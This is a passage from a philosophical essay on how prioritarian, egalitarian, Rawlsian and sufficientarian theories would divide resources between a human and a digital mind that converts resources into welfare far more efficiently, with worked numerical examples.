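
The transfer test works for small steps, but some choices are all or nothing. Suppose a project would greatly improve the digital mind's life but needs 40 of the human's 100 units. At γ = 1, a moderately large benefit justifies the project. The digital mind has to rise from 200 to at least about 333, because the human falls from 100 to 60 and both changes are by a factor of 5/3.

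At γ = 2 no benefit is large enough. The moral value of a being's welfare is then −1/*w*, which gets closer to zero as welfare rises but never reaches it. The digital mind starts at −1/200, or −0.005, so even an infinitely good life could add no more than 0.005. The human's fall from 100 to 60 takes her from −0.01 to about −0.0167, a loss of 0.0067. The lowest level to which any benefit to the digital mind could justify pushing her is the *x* for which

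1/*x* = 0.01 + 0.005,

which is about 66.7.

Such a limit exists if and only if γ is above 1. The human's floor is about 34 at γ = 1.5 and about 89 at γ = 3. The floor also depends on the digital mind's starting point. A mind at 50 has 0.02 to gain at γ = 2, which lowers the human's floor to about 33. Each further digital mind could add another gain, so the floor of 66.7 holds only when one mind is competing with her.

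The philosopher Luca Stroppa argues that limiting the moral value of a single life in this way has the important advantage of avoiding what he calls the Monstrous Conclusion, the claim that for any population, there is a better one that consists of just one individual. If we rank populations by total welfare, a single being would be better than a hundred billion people with excellent lives, provided its welfare exceeded all of theirs put together. Ranking populations by average welfare also implies the Monstrous Conclusion, as does a prioritarian total if the value of one being's welfare can grow without limit.

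This case differs from Nozick's utility monster because the one being exists instead of the hundred billion, so there are no victims and no inequality. Stroppa still finds the conclusion deeply implausible, and infers that harm and inequality cannot fully explain what is wrong with giving everything to a monster. He is also not persuaded by Parfit's complaint that we can't imagine a life so good, because we can understand the claim that no degree of goodness would be enough even if we can't grasp how good the life is.

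Stroppa's solution is Asymptotic Prioritarianism, under which the moral value of one being's welfare approaches an upper limit as that welfare rises but never reaches it. If good lives have positive value, enough of them are then better than any single life. Functions with γ above 1 have such a limit, but comparing populations of different sizes would require adding a constant to these functions, since otherwise every additional life would count as a loss.

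The drawback he concedes is a form of absolute priority. For any benefit to any person, there is a level of welfare so high that no benefit to a being at that level, however large, could matter more. At γ = 2, for example, saving the human from a fall from 100 to 99 is worth 1/9,900. All further gains to a digital mind with welfare above 9,900 are together worth less than that, so no improvement in its life, even one that multiplied its welfare by a billion, could justify her losing that one unit.

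He argues that prioritarians already accept something nearly as bad. If they would always give 100 units of welfare to one person rather than 101 to someone sufficiently better off, then by the same reasoning they would give 101 to that second person rather than 102.01 to someone far better off still, and so on. After enough steps, a benefit of 100 outweighs a benefit of any size, if the recipient of the larger benefit is well off enough. This follows even without an upper limit. At γ = 1, saving the human one unit outweighs a benefit of 1,000 to any digital mind above 99,000. Without the limit, however, a large enough benefit to that same mind would outweigh the human's one unit.

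This seems right, but it shows only that the drawback is familiar, not that it is small. To show the appeal of absolute priority, Stroppa asks whether we really need to know how much the same resources could do for Scrooge McDuck before giving a hungry child a meal. The example is persuasive largely because the child is hungry. The human at welfare 100 may be quite comfortable, yet the same function protects her from even a trivial loss, however much a sufficiently well-off mind would gain. Stroppa has reservations about the view and does not endorse it. He also points out that adding up bounded values across lives makes it easier for a huge number of barely good lives to outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones.

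### What could fix γ?

A prioritarian who wants to leave the human's 100 units alone needs a γ of at least 3.3. We could judge whether that is reasonable by looking at the choices prioritarians already make in human cases.

Parfit's example of Tom and Ted is little help in deciding how strong priority should be. Raising Tom from 10 to 20 is better than raising Ted from 80 to 91 for any γ above about 0.05, so a person could agree with Parfit about this case and be very nearly a utilitarian. He chose benefits of similar size because they make the disagreement with utilitarians clear, and he does not suggest that priority stops applying when the benefits differ more in size.

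Nagel's family example is more informative. Moving to the city puts the handicapped child at 10 instead of 9 and the healthy child at 20 instead of 25. At γ = 1 the suburb is still better, since ln(25/20) is 0.22 and ln(10/9) is 0.11. The city is better only when γ is above about 1.9. So a parent who chooses the city for purely prioritarian reasons has a fairly high γ, but at 1.9 she would still transfer about 10 of the human's 100 units to the digital mind. Parfit's figures for the two children are only illustrative, but they suggest that a person could have strong prioritarian sympathies and still have a γ below 3.3.

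Raising γ to 3.3 to protect the human would also make a small benefit to a person at welfare 10 count about 2,000 times as much as the same benefit to a person at 100. Some people may accept this when the first person is in agony, but the same weights would apply in setting taxes and rationing medical care. A prioritarian who uses a high γ only when the better-off party is a digital mind gives up impartiality between digital minds and humans.

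Surveys could in principle be used to estimate γ. A researcher might ask how many units of benefit to someone twice as well off would matter as much as one unit to the worse-off person. An answer of 2 corresponds to γ = 1, an answer of 4 to γ = 2, and an answer of 10 to γ = 3.3, at least for small benefits.

However, people's judgments don't fit the formula very well. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux 2021) reviews questionnaire studies and incentivized laboratory experiments, and reports that a large fraction of subjects reject the Pigou-Dalton principle, which every positive γ implies. Subjects who are indifferent to transfers from the better off to the worse off might be utilitarians, with a γ of zero, but no γ of zero or more fits those who think such transfers make things worse.

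Judgments about medical treatment vary too. Respondents to one questionnaire chose whether an older or a younger patient should receive the same extension of life. About half chose the younger patient, about a third were indifferent, and about a fifth chose the older. Someone who gives priority to people whose lives as a whole are worse would normally choose the younger patient, who has had fewer years of life.

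Two other findings in the review make it hard to infer γ from people's answers. Schokkaert and Tarroux found that subjects care a good deal about why incomes differ, which suggests many are not applying a purely patterned principle. Presumably they would also want to know how the digital mind got its welfare of 200. People also choose differently as social planners than they do behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which position will be their own, so caution about their own prospects can be mistaken for concern for the worse off.

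Estimates based on income need a further correction, because the parameter in Atkinson's measure applies to money rather than welfare. Suppose everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income. A utilitarian who gives no priority to the worse off will then rank income distributions in the same way as someone who applies the formula to income with a parameter of 1. An estimate of 1 for income is therefore compatible with a γ of zero for welfare.

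Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority would not necessarily support prioritarian policies. A majority could be wrong about ethics, so prioritarianism could still be right, but prioritarians can't appeal to common opinion for their value of γ. They have to rely on their own judgments about cases, and the cases people feel most confident about involve humans whose welfare differs far less than a human's might differ from a super-beneficiary's.

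### Where is zero welfare?

Prioritarians who agree on γ could still disagree about the existing-holdings case, because the formula uses the ratio of welfare levels. Whether the digital mind is twice as well off as the human depends on where zero welfare is set, just as one temperature can be twice another in Celsius (20 and 10 degrees) but not in Fahrenheit (68 and 50).

Suppose we add 100 to both levels, putting the human at 200 and the digital mind at 300. Every gain and loss stays the same size, and a utilitarian would recommend the same transfer. But the digital mind is now only 1.5 times as well off as the human, and the cut-off rises from 3.3 to ln 10/ln 1.5, or about 5.7. The recommended transfer rises from 40 units to 85 at γ = 1, and from about 9 to about 25 at γ = 2. If we instead subtract 50 from both levels, the cut-off falls to about 2.1.

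A prioritarian who uses this formula therefore needs a meaningful zero, and could get it wrong even after measuring every gain and loss correctly. The obvious candidate for zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the being who lives it. It is hard to say which human lives are like that, and harder for digital minds, because we would also have to decide whether long stretches of idle processing are neutral and whether a digital mind's mildest states correspond to anything in a human life.

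The formula also breaks down for lives below zero. At γ = 2, a life of misery at −10 would get a value of −1/(−10), or 0.1, which is higher than the value of any good life. At γ = 1 it would get no value at all, since negative numbers have no real logarithm. Putting zero at the worst possible life would avoid this, but it could remove nearly all of the human's protection. If digital minds can feel pleasures far beyond the human range, they can presumably feel far worse pains too. Suppose the worst possible digital life is 10,000 units below a neutral one. The human is then at 10,100 and the digital mind at 10,200, and the human keeps all her holdings only if γ is above about 230, even though neither of them will ever experience suffering that severe.

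Another option is to change the function. The philosopher Lumer compares several candidates and argues that exponential functions fit prioritarian intuitions best. A simple example is −*e*^(−*aw*), where the number *a* plays the part of γ. The weight of a small benefit is then proportional to *e*^(−*aw*), and a small transfer to the digital mind is an improvement if

*W*ₐ − *W*ₕ < (ln *k*)/*a*.

Only the difference between the two levels matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the levels can be negative. In the existing-holdings case, the difference is 100 and *k* is 10, so the human keeps everything if *a* is at least 0.023.

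This solves the zero-point problem, but it makes the worse-off being's relative priority depend only on the size of the gap between the two beings. At *a* = 0.023, a lead of 100 reduces the weight of a benefit by a factor of ten, whether the beings are at 10 and 110 or at 10,010 and 10,110. In the first pair one being is nearly destitute, and in the second both have wonderful lives, so it is hard to believe that the worse-off being's claim is ten times as strong as the other's in both cases.

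Exponential functions of this kind also have an upper limit, so they too imply Stroppa's absolute priority, and at much lower levels of welfare than in the example with γ = 2. If *a* is just high enough to protect the human's holdings, no benefit to a digital mind with welfare above about 263, however large, can justify taking one unit from a human at 100. With the original formula and γ at its own cut-off of 3.3, the same is true of any digital mind above about 500.

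## What does equality require when humans need more to live equally well?

Egalitarians need neither a zero point nor a value for γ, because they compare the human's welfare with the digital mind's. Adding 100 to both does not change the comparison. The simplest egalitarian view is that a just distribution leaves everyone equally well off.

In the shared-pool case, equality of welfare gives the human 90.9 units and the digital mind 9.1, so that each has a welfare of 90.9. Prioritarians approach this division as γ grows. If the digital mind's conversion rate is *k*, the human's share is 100*k*/(*k* + 1), which rises with *k*. She would get 50 units if she shared with another human and 99.2 if she shared with a mind whose rate was 120. She does better with a super-beneficiary than with another human because the super-beneficiary needs very few units to match her welfare.

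Equalizing welfare, however, produces a total of only 182, against 1,000 if the digital mind gets everything. Even compared with a 50–50 split of resources, it lowers the digital mind's welfare by 409 to raise the human's by 41. An egalitarian has to explain why needing more resources entitles the human to so many of them.

### Poor conversion as a reason for more

Utilitarians often treat a person's low rate of converting resources into well-being as a reason to give them less. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen proposed the Weak Equity Axiom, which has the opposite effect. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, the axiom requires that the first person get more of a fixed total income than the second. Matsuyama, in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, quotes a weaker version that Sen published a year later,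 which requires only that the first person get no less than the second.

If the human and the digital mind hold equal amounts above zero, the human is worse off. The original axiom therefore requires that she get more than 50 of the 100 units, and the weaker version requires that she get at least 50. A prioritarian satisfies the original if γ is above 1, but only the weaker version if γ is exactly 1. Neither version requires equal welfare, or anything close to it. A division of 51 to 49 satisfies both, and it leaves the human with a welfare of 51 and the digital mind with 490.

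Sen (1979) made the problem famous in *Equality of What?* with the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any level of income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian gives the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person is doubly worse off, because he gets less utility from the same income and also has less income. Suppose his utility is the square root of his income and the pleasure-wizard's is twice the square root of hers. A utilitarian with 100 units of income to divide gives him 20 and her 80. He then has a quarter of her utility, whereas with equal incomes he would have had half.

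Sen's objection to utilitarianism concerns people who have lower total utility than others and also gain less from extra income, as the human does in the shared-pool case once the human and the digital mind have equal shares. Other people with low total utility gain a great deal from extra income, and a utilitarian would favor them. He says his objection does not require disadvantage to always outweigh efficiency. A view that gave some weight to each would already conflict with utilitarianism, which considers only efficiency.

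This is a retreat from the axiom, which Sen now calls "unnecessarily demanding" for rejecting utilitarianism. For example, if the digital mind's conversion rate were a million, the axiom would still forbid giving it 51 units and the human 49, although the unit in dispute would be worth a million to the digital mind and 1 to her. The pleasure-wizard example supports giving the human something, and perhaps a good deal, but giving her most of the pool however much the digital mind loses would need a further argument.

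Our sympathy for the disabled person may also depend on his being worse off than most people and than he would have been without the disability. The human in the shared-pool case has an ordinary human body, and seems inefficient only in comparison with digital minds. This difference matters if we compare each being's welfare with its own capacity, but not if we compare only levels of welfare.

### Expensive tastes and expensive needs

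The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man dividing his estate among his children, who include a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. If the father wants equality of welfare, he should divide the money so that the children end up as equal in welfare as possible. This seems right for the blind child, who needs more money to live as well as the others. But the playboy also needs more money than the poet to be equally well off, and most people would deny that this entitles him to a bigger share.

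An advocate for digital minds could turn this objection against humans. A human who wants vegetables, a heated room and a flight to see her sister might seem to have expensive tastes compared with a digital mind that lives well on a little electricity. The natural reply is that human needs are not cultivated tastes. She did not learn to need food, and she can't get rid of the need by learning to like something cheaper, so she most resembles the blind child in Dworkin's example.

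*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen 1989) draws this line using people who convert resources into welfare so badly that they need twice the usual amount. Some shop at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because they can't be bothered to walk to the street market. Others need kidney dialysis. Cohen thinks that making other people pay for the Fortnum's customers is exploitative, and that egalitarians should object to it as egalitarians. But the dialysis patients are merely unlucky, and Cohen takes the basic aim of egalitarianism to be removing the effects of exploitation and of bad luck that people could not have avoided. Having a human metabolism is surely a matter of luck in this sense.

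Cohen mentions the complaint that paying for people with kidney failure lowers everyone else's welfare too much. He allows that it may be right, but it is an objection to how much equality takes from others, and it does not show that the policy leaves anything unequal. The objection that the digital mind loses 409 units of welfare is of the same kind. An egalitarian might accept less equality because of it, but it does not show that 50–50 was the equal division.

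According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), several other egalitarians have similarly objected that Dworkin confuses the distinction between resources and welfare with the distinction between choice and luck. An egalitarian can care about welfare and still refuse to compensate people for tastes they deliberately cultivated. If they are right, the example of the champagne drinker is no reason to abandon the human's claim.

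However, the distinction protects only some of what humans consume. Food and heating are needs, but a house by the sea is not. Suppose a human could get just as much enjoyment from a virtual house at a thousandth of the cost, but refuses it because she wants a real one. Her poor conversion rate is then partly her own doing. Cohen admits that it is hard to say whether someone is at fault in a vast range of cases, such as that of grumpy people, who need extra resources to become even a bit cheerful.

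A digital mind can also be unlucky in its initial preferences, which its designers choose. Suppose a company builds one that gets only 0.1 units of welfare from each unit of resources. Equality of welfare then gives 90.9 units of the pool to the digital mind and 9.1 to the human, and both end up with a welfare of 9.1. The mind is no more at fault for its expensive tastes than the patient is for kidney failure. An egalitarian could require the company to provide the extra resources, but if the company has gone bankrupt, they have to come from the human's share. So equality of welfare favors whoever gets less welfare from each unit of resources, which need not be the human, and it could give unscrupulous designers a reason to build minds that are hard to satisfy.

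### Weighing equality against total welfare

Equality of welfare, as described so far, identifies the best way to divide the pool but doesn't rank the other divisions. An egalitarian also needs to say whether welfare levels of 50 and 500 are better or worse than 76 and 240. Sen discusses one complete ranking, which he calls leximin. A distribution ranks higher if its worst-off person is better off, with ties broken by comparing the second worst off, and so on.

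He derives leximin from a strong preference for equality. Take four welfare levels in descending order, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Someone concerned only with equality might always consider *b* and *c* at least as good as *a* and *d*, however large the gaps, because the middle pair is less unequal. Leximin follows if we also assume that an outcome is better when someone gains and nobody loses, that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, and that the ranking covers every possible case and depends only on welfare in the two outcomes being compared.

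But an egalitarian who ranks outcomes this way must ignore how much people gain or lose. In Sen's example, an outcome of 3 and 2 is better than 4 and 1, and it is better than 10 and 1 for the same reason. Limiting the priority to conflicts between two people does not help much. Sen reports a proof that, under the same requirements on the ranking, anyone who gives a worse-off person absolute priority over one better-off person must give her absolute priority over any number of them.

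A less extreme egalitarian could count both beings' welfare but give more weight to whoever has less. She might score a distribution as

*a* × (lower welfare) + *b* × (higher welfare),

with *a* greater than *b* (these are now weights, not welfare levels). Equal weights would make her a utilitarian, and setting *b* to zero would make her care only about the worse-off being. Suppose the digital mind gets *d* units from the shared pool and is the better off of the two. The score is then

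*a*(100 − *d*) + 10*bd* = 100*a* + (10*b* − *a*)*d*.

If *a*/*b* is below 10, every unit given to the digital mind raises the score, so it should get the whole pool. If *a*/*b* is above 10, units should go to the human until the two are equally well off, which happens when the human has 90.9 units. Giving the human more than that would lower the score, because the digital mind would then be worse off and its gains would be both larger and more heavily weighted. If *a*/*b* is exactly 10, giving the digital mind everything, making the two equally well off, and every division in between are equally good.

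So an egalitarian who counts the human's welfare 9.9 times as heavily as the digital mind's leaves her with nothing, while one who counts it 10.1 times as heavily gives her over 90% of the pool. A slight error in estimating the conversion rate could have the same effect. The switch is less abrupt when returns diminish. If the human's welfare is √*h* and the digital mind's is 10√*d*, the human gets the following shares:

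| *a*/*b* | Units to the human, constant rates | Units to the human, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | anything from 0 to 90.9 | 50 |
| 20 | 90.9 | 80 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 99.0 |

In the existing-holdings case, with constant rates, the threshold is again 10. An egalitarian with *a*/*b* = 5 would transfer all 100 of the human's units to a digital mind that already has twice her welfare. A prioritarian with γ = 2 starts out giving the human's welfare slightly less extra weight, 4 to 1, but would transfer only 8.8 units, because the prioritarian's weights change as the gap widens. The egalitarian's weights depend only on who is worse off, so they stay fixed whether the gap is 100 units or 1,200.

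### Levelling down

The same score can represent the view of someone who subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. Suppose she deducts *e* for each unit of difference in welfare between the two beings. The worse-off being then has a weight of 1 + *e* and the better-off being has a weight of 1 − *e*, so *a*/*b* reaches 10 when *e* is 9/11, or about 0.82. If *e* is above 1, the weight on the better-off being is negative, and she thinks a gain to that being makes things worse even if nobody loses.

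Parfit's levelling-down objection starts from such cases. Suppose that the digital mind in the existing-holdings case owes its welfare of 200 to the way engineers built it, and that nobody could transfer any of this advantage to the human. A fault then reduces its welfare to 100. The inequality is gone, but the digital mind has lost half its welfare and the human has gained nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the fault made things better in at least one respect. Parfit's own, harsher example is destroying sighted people's eyes solely to make everyone blind, with no benefit to those who were already blind.

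Most egalitarians would not consider the fault an improvement overall. With the penalty *e*, the outcome scores 300 − 100*e* before the fault and 200 after it, so the fault is an improvement only if *e* is above 1. An egalitarian with *e* = 0.9 would protect all the human's holdings and still regret the fault. Parfit objects that the fault isn't good in any respect. A prioritarian can agree with him, because the gap itself doesn't matter to her.

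An egalitarian has more difficulty avoiding the all-or-nothing switch. She could make the penalty grow faster than the gap, for example by deducting a thousandth of the gap's square from total welfare. The best division of the shared pool then gives the human about 54 units, and this amount doesn't jump when the conversion rate changes slightly. But once the digital mind is more than 500 ahead, each further gain to it increases the penalty by more than it increases total welfare. She would have to regard such a gain as bad overall, and a loss that brought the digital mind back to 500 ahead as good overall.

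The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin replies that the levelling-down objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that one outcome cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He rejects it, arguing that if vicious people flourished while saints suffered, something about the outcome would be bad, even if we could not help the saints and could only make the vicious less happy. He also appeals to choices that affect who will exist. Suppose a company can create either a digital mind with welfare 50 or a different one with welfare 200, and it creates the first. Nobody is worse off as a result, because the second mind never exists, but the company seems to have brought about the worse outcome.

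These examples make it hard to accept the Slogan without qualification. But someone can reject the Slogan and still find levelling down absurd because of what the digital mind loses. Unlike the vicious people, the digital mind has done nothing to deserve less. The fault also affects a mind that already exists, whereas the choice between two possible minds involves different beings. Temkin answers an argument that would have made egalitarianism incoherent, but he gives readers who see nothing good in the digital mind's misfortune little reason to change their view.

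Parfit allows another reply. Some egalitarians object to inequality only when it is unjust, and think injustice requires someone to have acted wrongly. They need not see the fault as any improvement, unless the engineers wronged the human by building a mind with a better life than hers. It isn't obvious how building it would have wronged her if the engineers took nothing from her to do it. But egalitarians who hold this view can't object merely because the digital mind is better off than she is.

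### Equal shares of resources

All of these views compare welfare. Dworkin instead favors equality of resources, which requires transferring resources until no further transfer would make people's shares more equal. The simplest version gives each party 50 units of the shared pool, whatever their conversion rates, and leaves the digital mind ten times as well off as the human.

The existing-holdings case is worse for the human. Suppose again that the digital mind gets its welfare of 200 from 20 units of resources, and that the human has 100 units. Equal shares would be 60 units each, so she would lose 40, as she would under prioritarianism with γ = 1.

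Equal shares need not consist of the same things. Half of the groceries would be useless to a digital mind, and a human might have little use for half of the server time. According to course notes from Pomona College, Dworkin would have people bid for resources in an auction to satisfy what he calls the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle to their own. If the human and the digital mind start with equal bidding power, the human can spend it on groceries and the digital mind on computing. They compete only for things both can use, such as land and electricity.

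Passing the envy test does not make their shares equally useful. Arneson (1989) describes Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities except that Smith has a severe physical handicap and needs expensive crutches. If they get equal resources, Smith has to spend most of his on crutches, while Jones can spend his on his aims. Arneson finds it forced to call this an equality worth caring about. The human could be in Smith's position. If she needs 40 of her 50 units for food, housing and medicine, and the digital mind needs only 1 of its 50 to keep running, she has 10 left for her other aims and it has 49.

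Dworkin's reply, as Arneson presents it, is to count some of a person's own traits as resources. If healthy legs are a resource, then Smith and Jones never had equal resources. By the same reasoning, a digital mind's inexpensive hardware would be one of its resources, and the human could claim more than 50 units of the pool to compensate.

Dworkin, as Cohen reads him, distinguishes people's resources from their preferences, so how much more a human should get depends on why the digital mind is efficient. If the mind needs little electricity, it has better resources than the human, who might be compensated for the difference. If it needs a lot of electricity but is delighted by almost anything, it merely has inexpensive tastes, and the human gets no compensation. A welfare egalitarian would give both minds the same share if they converted resources into welfare at the same rate. Dworkin's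 distinction makes sense for humans, who are partly responsible for their tastes, but it makes less sense for a digital mind whose designer chose both its preferences and its hardware.

### Primary goods and the difference principle

Rawls also compares what people have instead of how well their lives go. His primary goods are things that every rational person presumably wants, including rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Basic liberties cannot be traded for economic gains. For the other goods, his difference principle permits inequalities only if they work to everyone's advantage, and gives priority to whoever has the least. As Sen points out, Rawls compares people by an index of primary goods, though he is often credited with maximizing the *welfare* of the worst off.

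Maximizing the lowest welfare would give the human 90.9 of the 100 units in the shared pool. If resources stand in for primary goods, the difference principle would give her only 50, unless an unequal division would leave her with more. Suppose the digital mind would produce more if it could keep 60% of the total, raising that total to 150 units. The human would then get 60 units and the digital mind 90, which the difference principle permits because the human gets more than she would from an equal split of the original 100. Under this principle, a digital mind can therefore gain resources by being more productive, but not by getting more welfare from each unit.

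The difference principle gives Sen's disabled person neither more nor less because of his disability. Rawls worried that such hard cases distract our moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He adds that even outside the hard cases, people's needs vary widely depending on their health, climate, work and body size. He accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism, because an index of goods omits what the goods do for people.

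Sen proposes equalizing basic capabilities, such as being able to move around, get enough nourishment, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He does not return to welfare as the measure because a disabled person with a jolly disposition may be no worse off in utility than anyone else and still be unable to move about. By the capability standard, a cheerful human who lacked food would have a strong claim against a digital mind that had everything it needed, even if the two were equally happy.

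Matsuyama works out what equal capabilities could mean for dividing goods between two people, one of whom can do less with any given amount. He considers two rules. The first minimizes the difference between the sets of things they can do, and the second maximizes the set of things both can do. In one example with 10 units to divide, both rules give the disadvantaged person about 6.7. In another, that person gets about 6.2 under the first rule and about 5.7 under the second. Matsuyama proves that under either rule the disadvantaged person never gets less than half, in keeping with the weaker version of Sen's axiom.

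The proof assumes that with equal goods the advantaged person can do everything the other can, and more. That may be roughly true of two humans when one has a disability, but it is doubtful for a human and a digital mind. A digital mind might think a hundred times as fast but never taste food or hold a child. If each can do things the other can't, we have to decide how much each capability matters before we can say who has less. Sen concedes that the weights we give capabilities depend on the society in which we apply them, and a society of humans and digital minds might not agree on any.

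### Artificial persons

Sen's criticism assumes that a theory of justice should assess how people live rather than what goods they have. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend Rawls's reluctance to do so and apply it to AI. They start from his view that two moral powers make someone a full member of society: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient, although they do not think any current system has them.

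A person of this kind might have no welfare, if welfare requires feeling, and would then not count as a digital mind as the standard cases use the term. A utilitarian who measured welfare by feeling would give it resources only as a means of benefiting others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would include it in the distribution of primary goods. They imagine AI systems that have helped produce a society's wealth and obeyed its principles of justice, but whose human fellow citizens refuse them any share until someone can examine them and establish that they have experiences. The two philosophers argue that nobody could reasonably offer this as fair terms of cooperation.

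They object to inspecting inner states to measure welfare, as they do to inspecting them for sentience. To divide resources by welfare, a state would have to decide how one citizen's desire for a nature reserve compares with another's equally strong desire for a golf course, and reasonable citizens will disagree about that. They think that even if everyone agreed on a method, making a citizen's claims depend on an examination of her inner life would be disrespectful. On Rawls's view, the strength of people's desires does not determine the weight of their claims. A super-beneficiary therefore could not demand a larger share by proving how intensely it enjoys things, and nobody could reject an artificial person's claims because it enjoys nothing.

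Cohen makes fun of the same sort of inspection, imagining an official from a Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today. But he does not think intrusiveness counts against welfare as the thing to equalize. In his view, if measuring welfare is too invasive, we have a practical reason to distribute by resources instead, but people who end up with less welfare are still worse off in the respect that matters. He seems right about intrusion, but he does not answer Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's stronger claim that inner experience is not the state's business, however easily the state could measure it. He mentions that claim only to set it aside.

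Even that stronger claim does not commit us to equal shares. Rawls contrasts the strength of people's desires with their needs as citizens, and a state can find out that humans need food, shelter and medicine without asking how anything feels to them. A state that refused to compare the human's enjoyment with the digital mind's could still give her more than 50 units because she needs more to live, but it could not adjust the shares until both had a welfare of 90.9.

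Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the simplest way of applying Rawls's principles to AI, which is to include artificial persons on the same terms as humans, perhaps with hardware maintenance in place of health care. Rawls framed his principles for beings who are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and dependent on cooperation under moderate scarcity. An artificial person might copy itself, merge with its copies, restore an earlier version of itself and survive indefinitely. It might not need human cooperation, and it is unclear how many votes it should have. Humans choosing fair principles without knowing their own position would also have to consider the position of an artificial person, and they may lack the concepts to do so.

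Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively conclude that artificial persons would have valid claims, but that the content of those claims would differ greatly from ours. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should live under one constitution or as two groups with separate principles of justice. A human who accepts their argument can't assume she would keep half the pool under those principles, because the case for equal shares of primary goods depends on everyone needing roughly the same things.

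## What follows if justice only requires that everyone has enough?

Perhaps humans and digital minds don't need equal resources or equal welfare, as long as each has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view about money in a 1987 essay. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes Frankfurt's claim that inequality among people who all had enough would be "of no moral consequence". In his later book *On Inequality*, Frankfurt writes a little more cautiously that it would be "of no special or deliberate concern".

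Frankfurt called his version of sufficientarianism the doctrine of sufficiency. Philosophers usually follow Paula Casal in dividing sufficientarianism into a positive and a negative thesis, as *Why not More Equality?* explains. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold, and the negative thesis is that certain other distributive requirements, such as equality, do not matter. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, consider the positive thesis rather uncontroversial, and most of the dispute is about the negative one. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a weaker "shift thesis", according to which our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but need not disappear.

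### Dividing what is left over

Suppose a being has enough at welfare 50. In the shared-pool case, the human needs 50 units to reach that level and the digital mind needs 5, which leaves 45 units. How a sufficientarian divides these depends on what she believes about distribution above the threshold.

| Principle above the threshold | Units to the human | Units to the digital mind | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
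|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 95 | 5 to 50 | 50 to 95 | 50 to 500 |
| Largest total welfare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Half of the 45 units each | 72.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 275 |
| Prioritarianism with γ = 2 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 76.0 | 240 |
| Equal welfare | 90.9 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

A sufficientarian with no principle for dividing what is left once everyone has enough might be indifferent, and think every division equally just. Or she might be agnostic, and think only that the doctrine of sufficiency does not settle the matter. *Why not More Equality?* draws this distinction and places Shields on the agnostic side. Either way, the sufficientarian has no view about who should get the 45 units.

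Maximizing total welfare above the threshold gives all 45 remaining units to the digital mind. This splits the resources evenly only because the threshold is half of what the human could reach with the whole pool. With a threshold of 30, she would get 30 units and the digital mind 70. She always gets just enough to reach the threshold, whether the digital mind's conversion rate is 10 or a million.

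The threshold doesn't change how the prioritarian with γ = 2 divides the pool, because her division already puts both parties above 50. In this case the threshold changes a prioritarian's division only if her γ is below 1.

The philosopher Roger Crisp argues that we should stop favoring the worse off above some level of welfare. In his Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine either to ten rich people at a welfare level of 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at 90. Crisp thinks that being worse off than the super-rich doesn't give the rich a special claim to the wine. He explains priority by imagining an impartial spectator whose compassion for people who are badly off ends once they have enough. Above that point, he considers utilitarianism plausible.

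The human at 50 and the digital mind at 500 are a version of Crisp's Beverly Hills case with a much wider gap. One objection might be that the digital mind could use its wealth to dominate the human. Crisp would probably treat this as a separate issue, since he answers a similar reading of his case in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) by saying that his numbers represent individual well-being and that the case is meant to isolate the relevant factors from others. If the digital mind's wealth threatened to push the human below 50, a sufficientarian would already have a reason to limit that wealth.

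### When there is not enough for both

Now suppose the pool contains only 40 units. The human cannot reach 50 even with all of it, but the digital mind still needs only 5. The positive thesis does not determine what to do when someone must fall short, and sufficientarians have proposed several aims for such cases.

| Aim | Units to the human | Units to the digital mind | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
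|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many beings as possible at 50 | 0 to 35 | 5 to 40 | 0 to 35 | 50 to 400 |
| Smallest total shortfall | 35 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Smallest total of squared shortfalls | 35.1 | 4.9 | 35.1 | 48.5 |
| Help the worst off first | 36.4 | 3.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

The simplest sufficientarian view ranks allocations by how many individuals reach the threshold, which is how *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) describes sufficientarianism. Only the digital mind can reach the threshold here, so it must get at least 5 units. The human will be below 50 however the other 35 are used, so on this view giving them to her is no better than giving them to the digital mind or destroying them.

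Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, attribute the head-count view to Frankfurt and object to it partly for this reason. The view conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. It also conflicts with the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favors moving one unit of welfare from the digital mind at 50 to the human at 35 because this would narrow the gap without losing any welfare. The transfer would reduce the number of beings with enough from one to zero.

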